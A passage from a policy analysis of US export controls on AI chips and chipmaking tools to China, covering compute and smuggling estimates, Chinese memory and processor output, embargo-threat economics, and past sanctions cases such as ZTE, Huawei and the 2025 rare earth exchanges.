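| Chipmaking machines | Installed machines, as long as engineers can repair them | One to three years | After 2030 for advanced lithography, sooner for simpler tools |
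| Design software | Installed and smuggled copies | With the next generation of chips | Within a few years |

Design software looks like the weakest of these chokepoints. Huawei lost access to American technology in 2019 but has kept designing new AI processors.

### The chips China has and the chips it makes

Researchers often measure computing power in H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, which implies a total of about 2 million. Nvidia will ship about that many H100-equivalents in an average month of 2026.

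ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reaches a different total by working backwards from demand for AI services, assuming that about 20% of China's chips are running at any moment. Changing that share by one percentage point moves the total by roughly 186,000 H100s, which implies a total near 3.7 million. By either estimate, China bought most of its chips after 2022. If they last five or six years, few will wear out before 2028.

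Chinese companies delivered 1.65 million of the roughly 4 million AI chips sold in China in 2025, including about 812,000 from Huawei, according to figures from the research firm IDC reported by Tom's Hardware. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend processors in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's output of 23 million H100-equivalents. Bresnick's forecast of 750,000 new Huawei chips corresponds to only one model in Huawei's total, the Ascend 950PR.

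Much of that output still depends on foreign memory. The table breaks down Epoch AI's total by type of memory. The last column is an estimate based on each model's speed.

| Memory in Huawei's 2026 chips | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled | 510,000 | 380,000 |
| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 | 120,000 |

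Without foreign memory, Huawei's output would be about 43% lower. Chinese firms bought around 13 million memory stacks in the last months of 2024, just before American controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects the last of them to run out in 2026. A few months' warning thus gave Huawei enough memory for about two years.

### Memory is the tightest limit

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest memory maker, has begun making small quantities of HBM3E, an advanced type of high-bandwidth memory, according to The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) reports that only 20% to 30% of this output works. In late November, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) found that no Chinese company yet made high-bandwidth memory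 in volume. Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese memory may therefore be too high for 2026.

CXMT has plenty of money to improve. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 118.7 billion yuan ($17.8 billion), more than seven times what it was a year earlier (Zhang, 2026, *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*). Part of that increase came from a worldwide shortage that raised the price of ordinary memory. The shortage also gives CXMT a reason to keep making ordinary memory, which it already makes well.

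Epoch AI estimates that with only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei could make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output that year. On optimistic assumptions about new factories, the figure would reach 12 to 18 million in 2030, between half and three-quarters of what Nvidia makes in 2026. China's absolute shortage would ease considerably, but China would still be far behind, since Nvidia expects to keep growing too.

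Huawei may do somewhat better than this. In September it brought forward its next processor, the Ascend 960DT, by three quarters to early 2027 (Ma, 2026, *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*). A faster processor gets more computing out of each stack of memory, but it still needs the memory, which other Chinese chip designers also want. One of them, Cambricon, is aiming for 500,000 AI chips in 2026, and Tom's Hardware doubts that it can easily get enough memory or factory capacity.

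### What a ban on all chipmaking machines would add

Chinese factories have enough capacity to make processors in large numbers, but the processors are slow. In 2025 SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, forecast that SMIC would be able to process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. By Epoch AI's figures, SMIC's best process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia will use for its next chips. Epoch AI expects SMIC to remain at about the five-nanometre level until at least 2030 unless it gets better lithography machines.

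SMIC also takes about eight months to turn a wafer into a finished Ascend processor, compared with about three at TSMC, according to estimates that Tom's Hardware attributes to JP Morgan. This slowness is normally a weakness, but it would delay the effect of a cut-off. If SMIC could not start new wafers but could finish those already in production, Huawei would keep receiving processors for about eight months.

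A total cut-off would do more lasting damage to memory. Epoch AI forecasts that CXMT will increase its capacity for high-bandwidth memory from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. If CXMT could add no capacity after 2026, it would have about half the forecast capacity for chips that Huawei finishes in 2028, allowing for the five months between starting a wafer and finishing a chip. The shortfall would later grow to 70%. This is close to a worst case, because Chinese companies have stockpiled machines and make some of their own.

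A cut-off would also threaten Huawei's plan for the 2030s, which is to stack layers of circuits instead of making the circuits finer. Huawei expects its first stacked AI processor in 2030. The machines that bond the layers come from companies such as Besi in the Netherlands and EV Group in Austria, so a cut-off would need Austria's cooperation as well as that of the usual allies. Current export controls don't cover most of these machines. Chinese customers accounted for 45% of Besi's sales in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of the year. China's NAURA unveiled its own bonding machine in March 2026.

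The hardest thing to estimate is how long existing factories could run without foreign engineers and spare parts. American toolmakers withdrew their staff from YMTC, another Chinese memory maker, in late 2022. The company had to slow its expansion, but Downing describes it as booming four years later. YMTC is a weak guide to how long an advanced processor factory could run without foreign support, because it makes memory for phones and computers and could still buy parts from other countries.

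### Smuggled and rented computing

Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. The first method started with the chips reported in indictments and news stories, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases, assuming that investigators and journalists find about a quarter of the total, which gave about 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by what each probably sells, which gave about 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected.

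Smuggling of AI chips into China roughly tripled from 2024 to 2025, to about 480,000 H100-equivalents. At that rate, smugglers would bring in the equivalent of almost a quarter of China's end-2025 stock each year, or more than half of Huawei's 2026 output. A total cut-off would raise prices and attract more smugglers, but they can only take chips from the legal supply, and governments could watch buyers in Southeast Asia more closely. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

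Smuggling therefore reduces China's loss considerably but does not come close to replacing normal trade, since 480,000 is about 2% of Nvidia's 2026 output. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much high-bandwidth memory in 2028 as it could get at home, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would produce only 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

Rented computing could be as important as smuggling. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are available to rent. If Chinese companies rented just 5% of these, or 450,000, a cut-off would in one day take away about 18% of all the computing power they use. The November rule has already begun to close this route, so they may lose this computing power even without a cut-off.

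Legal sales could have made China much more dependent. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Washington think tank IFP, estimates that the January 2026 rule could allow exports of up to a million chips. A million H200s would have increased China's computing power by about half, but Beijing let in very few.

### Why an expected embargo changes behaviour before it comes

The economists Ruth Arad and Arye Hillman argued in 1979 that a country facing a possible embargo may do better by making some goods at home, at a loss, while it can still import them. Their article, *Embargo Threat, Learning and Departure from Comparative Advantage*, starts from the usual case for trade, in which a country gains by buying goods that foreigners make more cheaply. It then adds the possibility of an embargo and the fact that producers improve with practice.

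Suppose a country needs 100 chips a year. Imported chips cost 1 each, and chips made at home by beginners cost 3, so a one-year embargo would cost the country an extra 200. If it makes 20 of its chips at home this year, it pays 40 more than it needs to, but the practice cuts the cost of later homemade chips to 1.5. An embargo next year would then cost it an extra 50 instead of 200, a saving of 150. The practice is therefore worth the extra 40 if the chance of an embargo is above about 27%.

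The practice also weakens the threat. It lowers the most that the supplier could demand from 200 to 50, even if the supplier never imposes the embargo. Knowledge remains after the emergency ends, whereas a stockpile only delays the loss and has to be rebuilt after it is used.

CXMT's memory yields are poor, so it could raise output substantially through practice. If 25% of its memory works, reaching 50% would double its output without new machines. Software also improves with use. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, failed even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia's. But Epoch AI thinks Huawei's software could become competitive if enough Chinese laboratories had to use it and report its faults.

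A company that struggles with Huawei's software does all the work itself, while its competitors also benefit from the faults it finds. Each company would therefore rather let the others practise with it. Beijing can solve this problem with subsidies or by telling data centres to buy Chinese chips, and it does both. Practice helps less with the most advanced lithography machines, where years of expensive work may still produce nothing usable. A ban on machines can also make practice harder, because engineers cannot learn to run a factory that lacks the equipment.

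### Chinese firms after the 2007 controls

The best test of whether export controls make Chinese firms more inventive comes from a 2007 American rule that restricted sales to China of civilian goods with possible military uses. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines how Chinese importers responded.

The draft rule covered 77 categories of goods, but the American government removed 18 of them before the rule took effect. Liu and colleagues compared firms that had imported the restricted goods before 2007 with firms that had imported only goods in the 18 removed categories. They used Chinese customs records, company surveys and patent applications from 2000 to 2013, and their sample contained 10,382 firms.

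The affected firms' imports of restricted goods from the United States fell by about 90%, compared with the other group. Their imports of the same goods from all countries fell by 55%, so other foreign suppliers replaced only part of the lost supply. Research spending rose by 49% and patent applications by 41%. Private firms accounted for most of this increase in innovation. The affected firms' sales fell by 3.4%.

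Chinese companies that supplied similar goods to the affected firms also filed more than four times as many patent applications in the restricted technologies, but the increase was only 0.07 applications per supplier per year, from a base of about 0.02. Liu and colleagues had to identify these suppliers from 2014 tax invoices, so some may have become suppliers because of the controls.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Washington removed goods from the list partly because China could get them elsewhere, so the two groups of firms differed in how easily they could replace what they bought. But their patenting followed similar trends before 2007, which makes this difference less worrying. When Liu and colleagues matched firms more closely, the rise in patents remained clear but the rise in research spending was no longer statistically significant. Another check used fewer firms and gave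 estimates of similar size, but with much more uncertainty.

Patents also measure effort better than success. Liu and colleagues found that patent applications that were later granted also increased, which suggests that the firms were doing more than copying foreign designs. That finding doesn't show whether the firms ever made goods as good as the ones they had lost.

### Chinese firms on the Entity List

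*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) found that Chinese firms on the US Entity List shrank severely, which at first seems to contradict these results. The three researchers work at MITRE, a research organisation that advises the American government. They matched the list with company accounts for 2012 to 2024 and compared 149 Chinese firms on the list with about 2,100 similar firms that were not.

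Revenue at firms listed by Washington fell by 58%, assets by 36% and staff by 33%, relative to the comparison group. Albertson and colleagues found no significant change in profit or in the solvency ratio, a measure of whether a company can pay its debts. Revenue was down 35% after one year and 82% after five, but the five-year figure covers only firms listed before 2020.

The 149 firms are a small part of the 1,227 Chinese entries on the list. To be included, a firm needed at least three years of accounts after its listing, so the sample leaves out companies that closed quickly. The firms' average revenue before listing was about 700 million yuan, or roughly $100 million, so the results are weak evidence about giants such as Huawei. Albertson and colleagues also could not see whether firms had moved business to new companies with other names, which would make the losses look larger than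 they were.

The two studies measure different things and are mostly compatible. Both find lower sales, though the Entity List does far more damage because it covers nearly every American product a firm might want. A firm can also shrink while doing more research. Albertson and colleagues cite several studies in which listed firms raised their research intensity, the share of revenue they spend on research. Higher intensity doesn't necessarily mean more research, since a firm that lost 58% of its revenue and kept the same research budget would more than double its research intensity.

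Neither study estimates the effect of a total cut-off. When Washington lists one company, its Chinese competitors can take many of its customers, so China loses less than the company. A total cut-off would hit those competitors too, and they would all need replacements at the same time. That would worsen the early shortage but also give Chinese suppliers a much larger market.

### Japan's restrictions on South Korea

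In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened export controls on three materials that South Korea's chip and screen makers needed. Exporters now had to get a separate licence for each shipment. Japanese companies made about 90% of the world's photoresist, the light-sensitive coating for wafers, and most of the very pure hydrogen fluoride that chipmakers use for etching and cleaning. The third material, fluorinated polyimide, goes into flexible screens.

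Japan never stopped the supply completely, and South Korean chip factories kept running. But South Korea's imports of hydrogen fluoride from Japan fell from about $67 million in 2018 to $9 million in 2020 and $8 million in 2022, according to South Korean trade figures. Between 2018 and 2022, Japan's share of South Korea's hydrogen fluoride imports fell from about 42% to 8%, while its share of photoresist imports fell only from about 93% to 77%. Japan lifted the restrictions in March 2023.

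South Korean officials presented the figures as proof that the country could replace Japanese materials. This is partly true for hydrogen fluoride, because South Korean companies such as Soulbrain began supplying purer acid to the chipmakers. But these companies still bought much of their raw material from China, so South Korea partly replaced its dependence on Japan with dependence on China. The trade category also combines ordinary acid with the very pure kind, so it is hard to tell how much of the very pure acid they replaced.

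The photoresist figures probably exaggerate the change. Some of the new imports came from Belgium, where the Japanese company JSR produces photoresist in a joint venture, and other Japanese firms expanded their factories in South Korea, so the Japanese companies kept many of their customers. The Japanese government still lost some of its leverage, because it cannot use export licences to block deliveries from factories in South Korea.

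This episode is the basis for Park's model of how a ban lets new suppliers into a market. The import figures support the model for hydrogen fluoride, which South Korean companies already knew how to make in less pure forms. They support it much less for photoresist, since Japan still supplied more than three-quarters of South Korea's imports in 2022, about three years after the restrictions began. A supplier seems to lose its position fastest where the buyer is already close to making the product.

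### Using the cut-off, threatening it or continuing to supply

For goods that China can nearly make already, carrying out a cut-off is probably the fastest way to weaken it. Chinese firms increased their research after the 2007 controls, and South Korea found other sources of hydrogen fluoride within two years. Liu and colleagues cite research showing that China's own cuts to rare earth exports in 2010 similarly led to new supplies and more innovation elsewhere. Investors expect the same from the latest American measures. Shares in Chinese AI chip suppliers surged in late November 2026 as the restrictions tightened, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand*.

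There is much less evidence about threats that a state never carries out. The 2007 rule offers a small test, because Washington published the draft almost a year early. Imports of the goods rose slightly in advance, which may have been stockpiling, but patenting rose only after the rule took effect. The rush to buy memory in late 2024 fits this pattern. Firms seem to respond to a warning first by buying more, and to start the slower work of replacing the goods when they lose the supply. But one year may have been too short for the learning that Arad and Hillman described.

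Dependence lasts longest when the buyer trusts the supply to continue. South Korea bought nearly all its photoresist from Japan for years because it saw little reason to do otherwise. Nvidia once had 95% of the Chinese market, by its own account, and still had 55% in 2025 after three years of restrictions. But Washington can no longer convince China that the supply is secure. Beijing was subsidising its own chipmakers by 2014, and it turned down most of the H200s it could have bought in 2026. Continued sales would probably slow China's move to domestic chips, but they would not stop it.

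Withholding chips tends to shorten China's dependence on foreign chips, but withholding the machines that make them can prolong it. SMIC's best mass-production process in 2026 is still in the seven-nanometre class, and TSMC was already making Huawei's Ascend 910 at seven nanometres in 2019. Years of restrictions on the most advanced machines have not led to a Chinese replacement, and the lack of these machines has also slowed China's progress in processors and memory.

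There is fairly good evidence that controls increase the effort to replace restricted goods, but much weaker evidence on how soon that effort succeeds. Only the 2007 study has a convincing comparison group, and it covers a period when Chinese industry was less advanced and the controls were milder. It is a reasonable guess that threats alone lose their effect more slowly than actual cut-offs, based on one draft rule and one rush to stockpile.

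## What past threats and cut-offs show

Washington has withheld goods from Moscow and Beijing several times since 1980, and Beijing has withheld rare earths from Washington. None of these measures came close to a total cut-off of AI hardware. The table compares seven of them, six American and one Chinese.

| Case | Demand | What the issuing state stood to lose | Carried out? | How long | What the rival conceded |
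|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grain, 1980 | Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan | A large market for its farmers | Yes, in part | 16 months | Nothing |
| Gas pipeline, 1981–82 | An end to martial law in Poland | Equipment sales, allied goodwill | Yes | 11 months | Nothing clearly linked to the ban |
| ZTE, 2018 | That the company keep an earlier settlement | $2.3 billion a year in sales | Yes | 3 months | The company: $1.4 billion and new management. Beijing: nothing visible |
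| Huawei, 2019–20 | None that Washington spelled out | About $11 billion a year in chip sales | Yes, with many exceptions | Still in force | Nothing |
| Chip design software, mid-2025 | Faster rare earth exports | About $1.5 billion a year in sales | Yes | About 5 weeks | A promise of export licences, in an exchange |
| "Critical software", October 2025 | Withdrawal of new rare earth controls | Unknown | No | 3 weeks | A one-year pause, in an exchange |
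| China's rare earth controls, 2025 | Lower tariffs, looser technology controls | $3.4 billion a year in exports, plus American retaliation | Yes in April; mostly paused in October | April controls still in force | Lower tariffs, restored software, a suspended export rule |

### Grain and gas pipes

President Jimmy Carter stopped most grain sales to the Soviet Union in January 1980, after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan. He honoured an agreement to supply 8 million tonnes a year but blocked another 17 million that the Soviet Union wanted to buy. Argentina, Canada and other exporters replaced much of the blocked grain. American farmers resented the embargo, and Ronald Reagan ended it in April 1981, as he had promised. Soviet troops stayed in Afghanistan until 1989. This case is weak evidence about a chokepoint such as ASML's machines, because so many countries sell grain.

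Reagan then tried withholding equipment that was harder to replace. In December 1981, after Poland's Soviet-backed government declared martial law, he banned American companies from supplying a pipeline that would carry Soviet gas to Western Europe. In June 1982 he extended the ban to European companies that used American technology, much as the foreign direct product rule does now. Western European governments objected, and some told their companies to deliver anyway. Reagan lifted the ban in November, more because of the allies' resistance than because of lost sales, and the pipeline was carrying gas within about two years.

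### ZTE

In March 2017 ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, settled charges of sending American equipment to Iran and North Korea. It paid $892 million and agreed to a seven-year ban on receiving American goods, which would take effect only if it broke the settlement. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche* (2018), ZTE then falsely told the government that it had disciplined the employees responsible, or would do so, when it had paid them bonuses instead. Washington activated the ban on 15 April 2018, and within weeks ZTE stopped its main operations.

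ZTE had far more to lose from a ban than from disciplining 35 employees, so it must have thought either that nobody would find out or that the penalty would be milder. Expecting a milder penalty was reasonable. MassPoint PLLC's *Government Professionals (Staff) Recommended a Lesser Monetary Penalty*, a law firm's note, quotes Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross as saying that his staff had recommended collecting a suspended $300 million fine, but Ross chose the ban.

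American suppliers lost a large customer. ZTE had bought from 211 American exporters in 2017 and paid more than $100 million each to Qualcomm, Broadcom, Intel and Texas Instruments, according to The National's *China's ZTE paid over $2.3 billion to U.S. exporters last year*. Some smaller firms depended more heavily on ZTE. Shen (2018) reported in *Saving ZTE Isn't Just About Chinese Jobs* that Oclaro, an optical component maker, got about a sixth of its revenue from ZTE.

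President Trump gave a different reason for backing down. On 13 May, four weeks into the ban, he wrote that he and Xi Jinping were working to get ZTE back into business because "too many jobs in China" had been lost. His trade adviser Peter Navarro later called the reprieve a goodwill gesture to Xi, according to a Reuters report in Lincoln Daily News.

The Commerce Department lifted the ban on 13 July. By then ZTE had paid $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow, replaced its board and senior managers, and agreed to ten years of oversight by monitors the department chose. The ban is now a threat again, because Washington can reimpose it until 2028.

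The U.S. ban on ZTE quickly punished the company but achieved nothing visible as pressure on Beijing. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. lifts ban on ZTE* (2018) describes lifting the ban as a key Chinese demand in trade talks, but those talks had stalled by the time Washington lifted it. That same week, Trump threatened tariffs on $200 billion of Chinese goods.

The ban on ZTE was also hard to sustain because it was so severe. ITIF (2018) argued that using this law to destroy a company would have been unprecedented. ZTE could not survive for long without American parts, so Washington had only a few months to choose between destroying the company and lifting the ban. A cut-off of AI hardware would hurt China more slowly, giving both governments more time to bargain.

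### Huawei

Washington put Huawei on the Entity List ten months after backing down in the ZTE case, and the company is still on the list. Until that listing, Beijing could have concluded from the ZTE case that Washington would always back down.

Within days the government issued a 90-day licence that let some business with Huawei continue, which at first looked like another retreat. The U.S. Department of Commerce said that telephone network operators needed time to make other arrangements (*Department of Commerce Issues Limited Exemptions on Huawei Products*, 2019), and it kept renewing the licence until August 2020. American suppliers also stood to lose a lot of business. Fortune (2019) put American chip sales to Huawei at roughly $11 billion a year and reported that NeoPhotonics, a Californian optical company, had earned about 47% of its revenue from Huawei in one recent quarter.

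The listing also left TSMC free to make Huawei's processors in Taiwan. In May 2020 the U.S. Department of Commerce extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that Huawei designed. In August it widened the rule to cover almost any chip made with American technology, whoever had designed it, and listed another 38 Huawei affiliates. TSMC stopped deliveries to Huawei that September, 16 months after the original listing, and Huawei had used the time to stockpile chips.

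Huawei's revenue fell from a record 891 billion yuan in 2020 to 637 billion in 2021. Its phone business had shrunk because it couldn't get advanced chips or Google's software, and it had sold Honor, its cheaper phone brand. By 2025 revenue had recovered to 881 billion yuan, according to Nikkei Asia's *Huawei revenues nearly back to pre-US-clampdown level amid AI boom*. Huawei (2026) reports that it spent 192 billion yuan on research that year, or 21.8% of its revenue, up from about 142 billion in 2020. Huawei would probably have grown a great deal without the restrictions, so they did lasting harm. But it survived and became China's largest maker of AI chips.

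Exceptions to the cut-offs made it easier for restricted Chinese companies to survive. Tom's Hardware reports that from 2018 to 2023 the US government approved licences worth $335 billion for sales to these companies. A licence sets the most a company may sell, so actual sales were probably much lower.

Washington never told Huawei or Beijing what would end the restrictions. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Restrictions on Huawei Technologies* lists charges of financial fraud, sanctions violations and conspiracy to steal trade secrets alongside the export rules. In June 2019, while restarting trade talks with Xi, Trump said American companies could resume some sales to Huawei. Neither Huawei nor Beijing could comply with a demand that kept changing, so the case is closer to denial than to a failed threat. It still matters for credibility because it shows that Washington can keep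 a costly restriction in place across three presidential terms.

Fuller (2021), in *China's Counter-Strategy to American Export Controls in Integrated Circuits*, found that the Huawei restrictions had exposed China's particular weakness in chipmaking machines and design software. He also warned that wider sanctions would make more Chinese and foreign companies willing to help China replace American technology. In 2025, Washington restricted sales of design software to the whole country.

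### The exchanges of 2025

The 2025 dispute between the United States and China is the closest parallel to a cut-off of AI hardware, because each government controlled supplies that the other's industries needed. On 2 April Trump announced steep tariffs on most of the world. Two days later China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. In May the two governments agreed in Geneva to reduce their tariffs for 90 days, and Washington expected rare earth exports to resume. When China was slow to issue licences, Washington stopped deliveries of chip design software, parts for aircraft engines and ethane, a gas used to make plastics.

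Synopsys and Cadence had earned roughly 16% and 12% of their 2024 revenue in China, about $1.5 billion in total. Synopsys withdrew its financial forecasts. It also needed Beijing's approval for its $35 billion purchase of Ansys, an engineering software company, so it had much more at risk than its Chinese sales. After talks in London in June, Beijing promised to approve rare earth exports, and Washington lifted its restrictions on the software at the start of July. Beijing approved the Ansys purchase less than two weeks later.

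The software stop may have made Beijing release the rare earths, which would be a rare success for an American technology threat. But Beijing could also have used the rare earths to recover software that Chinese companies had been buying freely in April. The return of Nvidia's H20 chip in the same month as the software makes the second interpretation somewhat more likely. Both governments mostly undid what they had done since April, so neither gained much overall.

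In late September America's Affiliates Rule extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. On 9 October China announced controls on more rare earths and on foreign goods containing small amounts of Chinese ones. The controls on foreign goods resembled America's foreign direct product rule. The next day Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff and export controls on "any and all critical software", both from 1 November. American shares fell 2.7%, their largest one-day fall since April.

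Washington never defined "critical software." A ban on chip design tools would have cost American companies about as much as the halt in sales of those tools in May, but a ban that included operating systems and business programs would have cost them far more. Nobody could calculate what the threatened ban would cost the United States, so Beijing had to judge the threat without that figure.

Trump and Xi reached a truce in South Korea on 30 October. China paused the new controls for a year, and Trump dropped both threats, halved a 20% tariff linked to fentanyl and suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year. China also agreed to resume buying soybeans and crack down on the chemicals used to make fentanyl (Ganglani, 2026, *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*).

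This is the only case in the table in which a state got much of what it wanted from its rival without carrying out its threat. But Washington threatened huge tariffs at the same time and also gave up measures of its own, so nobody can say how much the software threat contributed. The controls Beijing gave up were three weeks old and mostly not yet in force. If Beijing can trade newly announced restrictions for lower tariffs, it has a reason to announce more.

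### Why Washington believed the rare earth threat

China earns very little from rare earths and the magnets made from them compared with the harm a ban would do to the United States. Beijing could therefore stop the sales without losing much money, which probably helps explain why Washington took the threat seriously.

But the lost rare earth exports were a small part of what Beijing risked. The United States imported more than $400 billion of Chinese goods in 2024, and an additional 100% tariff would have ended much of that trade. Beijing showed in April that it would accept this risk by matching American tariff increases until both countries' rates exceeded 100%. It had also withheld rare earths, and Ford had closed a factory for lack of magnets. By October, these actions gave Washington better evidence of Chinese resolve than a calculation of export revenue did.

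An earlier Chinese ban shows that a cut-off can fail even when it costs the state imposing it little. In December 2024, a day after Washington restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking machines, Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The ban cost China little, and Beijing kept it in place for 11 months, but Washington did not change the chip restrictions. Beijing was clearly willing to impose the ban, but the harm, which the US Geological Survey had estimated at only $3.4 billion for gallium and germanium, was too small to change American policy, as in the first hypothetical example, where there was little trade.

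Rare earths give China more power because magnets are cheap parts that expensive products cannot do without. The closest equivalent in an AI hardware cut-off is chip design software. Most of China's chip design industry relies on about $1.5 billion of it a year. The main difference is that losing the software would take longer to hurt, because engineers can keep using installed copies, while a carmaker runs out of magnets within months.

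Triolo, a consultant on China and technology policy who wants narrower controls, argues in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* that American chip controls forced Beijing to build its rare earth licensing system. He expects the licences to constrain American action against China for at least a decade. China's gallium ban fits his explanation well, but its April 2025 controls came straight after new tariffs. If he is right about how long the constraint will last, a state considering a threat must also weigh what the rival may build in response.

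### A truce with an expiry date

The truce of October 2025 was due to last a year. Trump and Xi extended it to 10 January 2027 when they met in Washington in September 2026, and agreed to set up a channel for talks on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that both governments formalised the extension on 9 November. The pause covers the wider controls announced in October 2025, but China still requires licences under the April rules, and its rare earth shipments remain far below their level before the trade war escalated.

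A week later the Commerce Department issued its rule on rented computing. *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures if Washington enforced it. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes an hour-long meeting with warm words on both sides. Earlier summits that year had produced trade and investment boards and a plan to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods, but this one settled neither chip controls nor rare earths. China's account of the meeting didn't mention either subject, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (AsiaOne, 2026).

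Five days after the summit, Beijing extended its suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony ban to 27 January, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). It could easily have retaliated by letting the suspension expire. It did keep a separate ban on sales to American military users, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Beijing could still answer the chip rule in some other way, but its first decision after the threat was to keep supplying the United States.

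Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, told Reuters that China had learned from experience to deliver its concessions in stages. Short extensions work similarly, since each expiry date gives Beijing another chance to threaten a cut-off without announcing anything new. Washington can use its suspended tariffs and the Affiliates Rule in the same way. The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in December. Companies that buy magnets or chips know only that supplies should continue until January, so they have good reason to stockpile and look for other suppliers.

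### Why rivals are threatened most and concede least

Political scientist Daniel Drezner's *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999) offers an explanation for this pattern. A government that expects many more disputes with the country threatening it fears that conceding now will weaken it in the next one, so it resists demands it might accept from a friend. The threatening country also expects further disputes, so it sees some benefit in harming its opponent and is quicker to impose sanctions. It hesitates to threaten a friend at all because it values the relationship.

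In the first hypothetical example, the rival would lose 60 by giving way. Suppose 35 of that comes from the demand itself and 25 from the rival's fear of being weaker in later disputes. A friendly country without that fear would lose only 35, so it would give way to a believable threat to make it lose 50. The rival would accept the loss of 50 instead.

Drezner tested the argument with data on past sanctions, a study of Russian pressure on other former Soviet republics, and a comparison of the two Koreas. In the 1970s South Korea abandoned a plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium after the United States, its ally, threatened to withdraw support. In 1994 North Korea froze its nuclear programme only in return for a promise of fuel oil and two reactors. The difference fits Drezner's prediction, but South Korea also depended much more on the United States, so the comparison does not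 isolate the effect of friendship.

The Chinese cases also fit Drezner's argument. ZTE accepted harsh terms because a company mainly wants to survive, while Beijing made concessions only in exchange for something. If Drezner is right, Washington should expect a threat against China to achieve less than China's losses alone would suggest. He also found that sanctions sometimes work against rivals, though they usually win smaller concessions.

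### The successful threats that studies miss

When a threat works, the state that made it doesn't need to impose sanctions, so studies that count only imposed sanctions miss that success. Suppose governments make 100 threats. In 35 cases the target gives way immediately, in 25 the issuing state backs down, and in 40 it imposes sanctions, which succeed 12 times. The success rate is 30% for imposed sanctions but 47% for all threats.

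Because of that omission, the best-known results are not fair estimates of how often threats succeed. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott, covers mostly imposed sanctions and counts about a third of its cases as at least partly successful. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), Robert Pape re-examined 40 cases that an earlier edition had counted as successes and accepted only five. He thought military force or other causes explained most of the rest.

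In 2014, Bapat, Morgan and Yoshiharu Kobayashi published a data set of 1,412 cases from 1945 to 2005 that covers threats as well as imposed sanctions. In about 40% of the cases, the state threatened sanctions but never imposed them. Targets conceded somewhat more often to threats than to imposed sanctions. In *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003), Drezner found a similar result for American disputes over trade, labour rights and the environment.

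This doesn't mean that carrying out a threat hurts a government's chances, because targets willing to give way tend to do so early, and sanctions then fall mostly on the stubborn ones. Counting only imposed sanctions also leaves out bluffs. If only 5 targets in the example had given way immediately and the issuing state had backed down 55 times, the true success rate would be 17%, below the 30% for imposed sanctions.

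Many cases in the threat data are commercial disputes between countries on good terms, such as quarrels over import barriers. A target gives up much less by lowering a tariff than China would by conceding on Taiwan. The data give some reason to prefer threats to cut-offs, but the average success rate in the data probably far overstates how often threats between two great powers would work.

### A simulated threat against Russia

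Mayer and colleagues used their model of trade and war to estimate whether the threat of sanctions could have prevented Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. They simulated a war with losses like those of the real one. It reduced Ukraine's output by 31%, Russia's output by only 0.16%, their trade with each other by 85%, and their trade with other countries by 15%. They then added the sanctions that the European Union, the United States and other countries later imposed, as if those governments had credibly promised them in 2021.

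Without that promise, the model gives a 94% chance that Russia and Ukraine would have settled their dispute peacefully in 2021. Promising the 2022 sanctions raises the chance to 97.5%, and promising the broader 2024 sanctions raises it to nearly 100%. Sanctions that apply whether or not Russia attacks slightly reduce the chance of peace, because they push Russia to rely more on its own products and leave it with less trade to lose in a war. This supports holding a cut-off in reserve rather than using it as denial, at least if the aim is to prevent an invasion.

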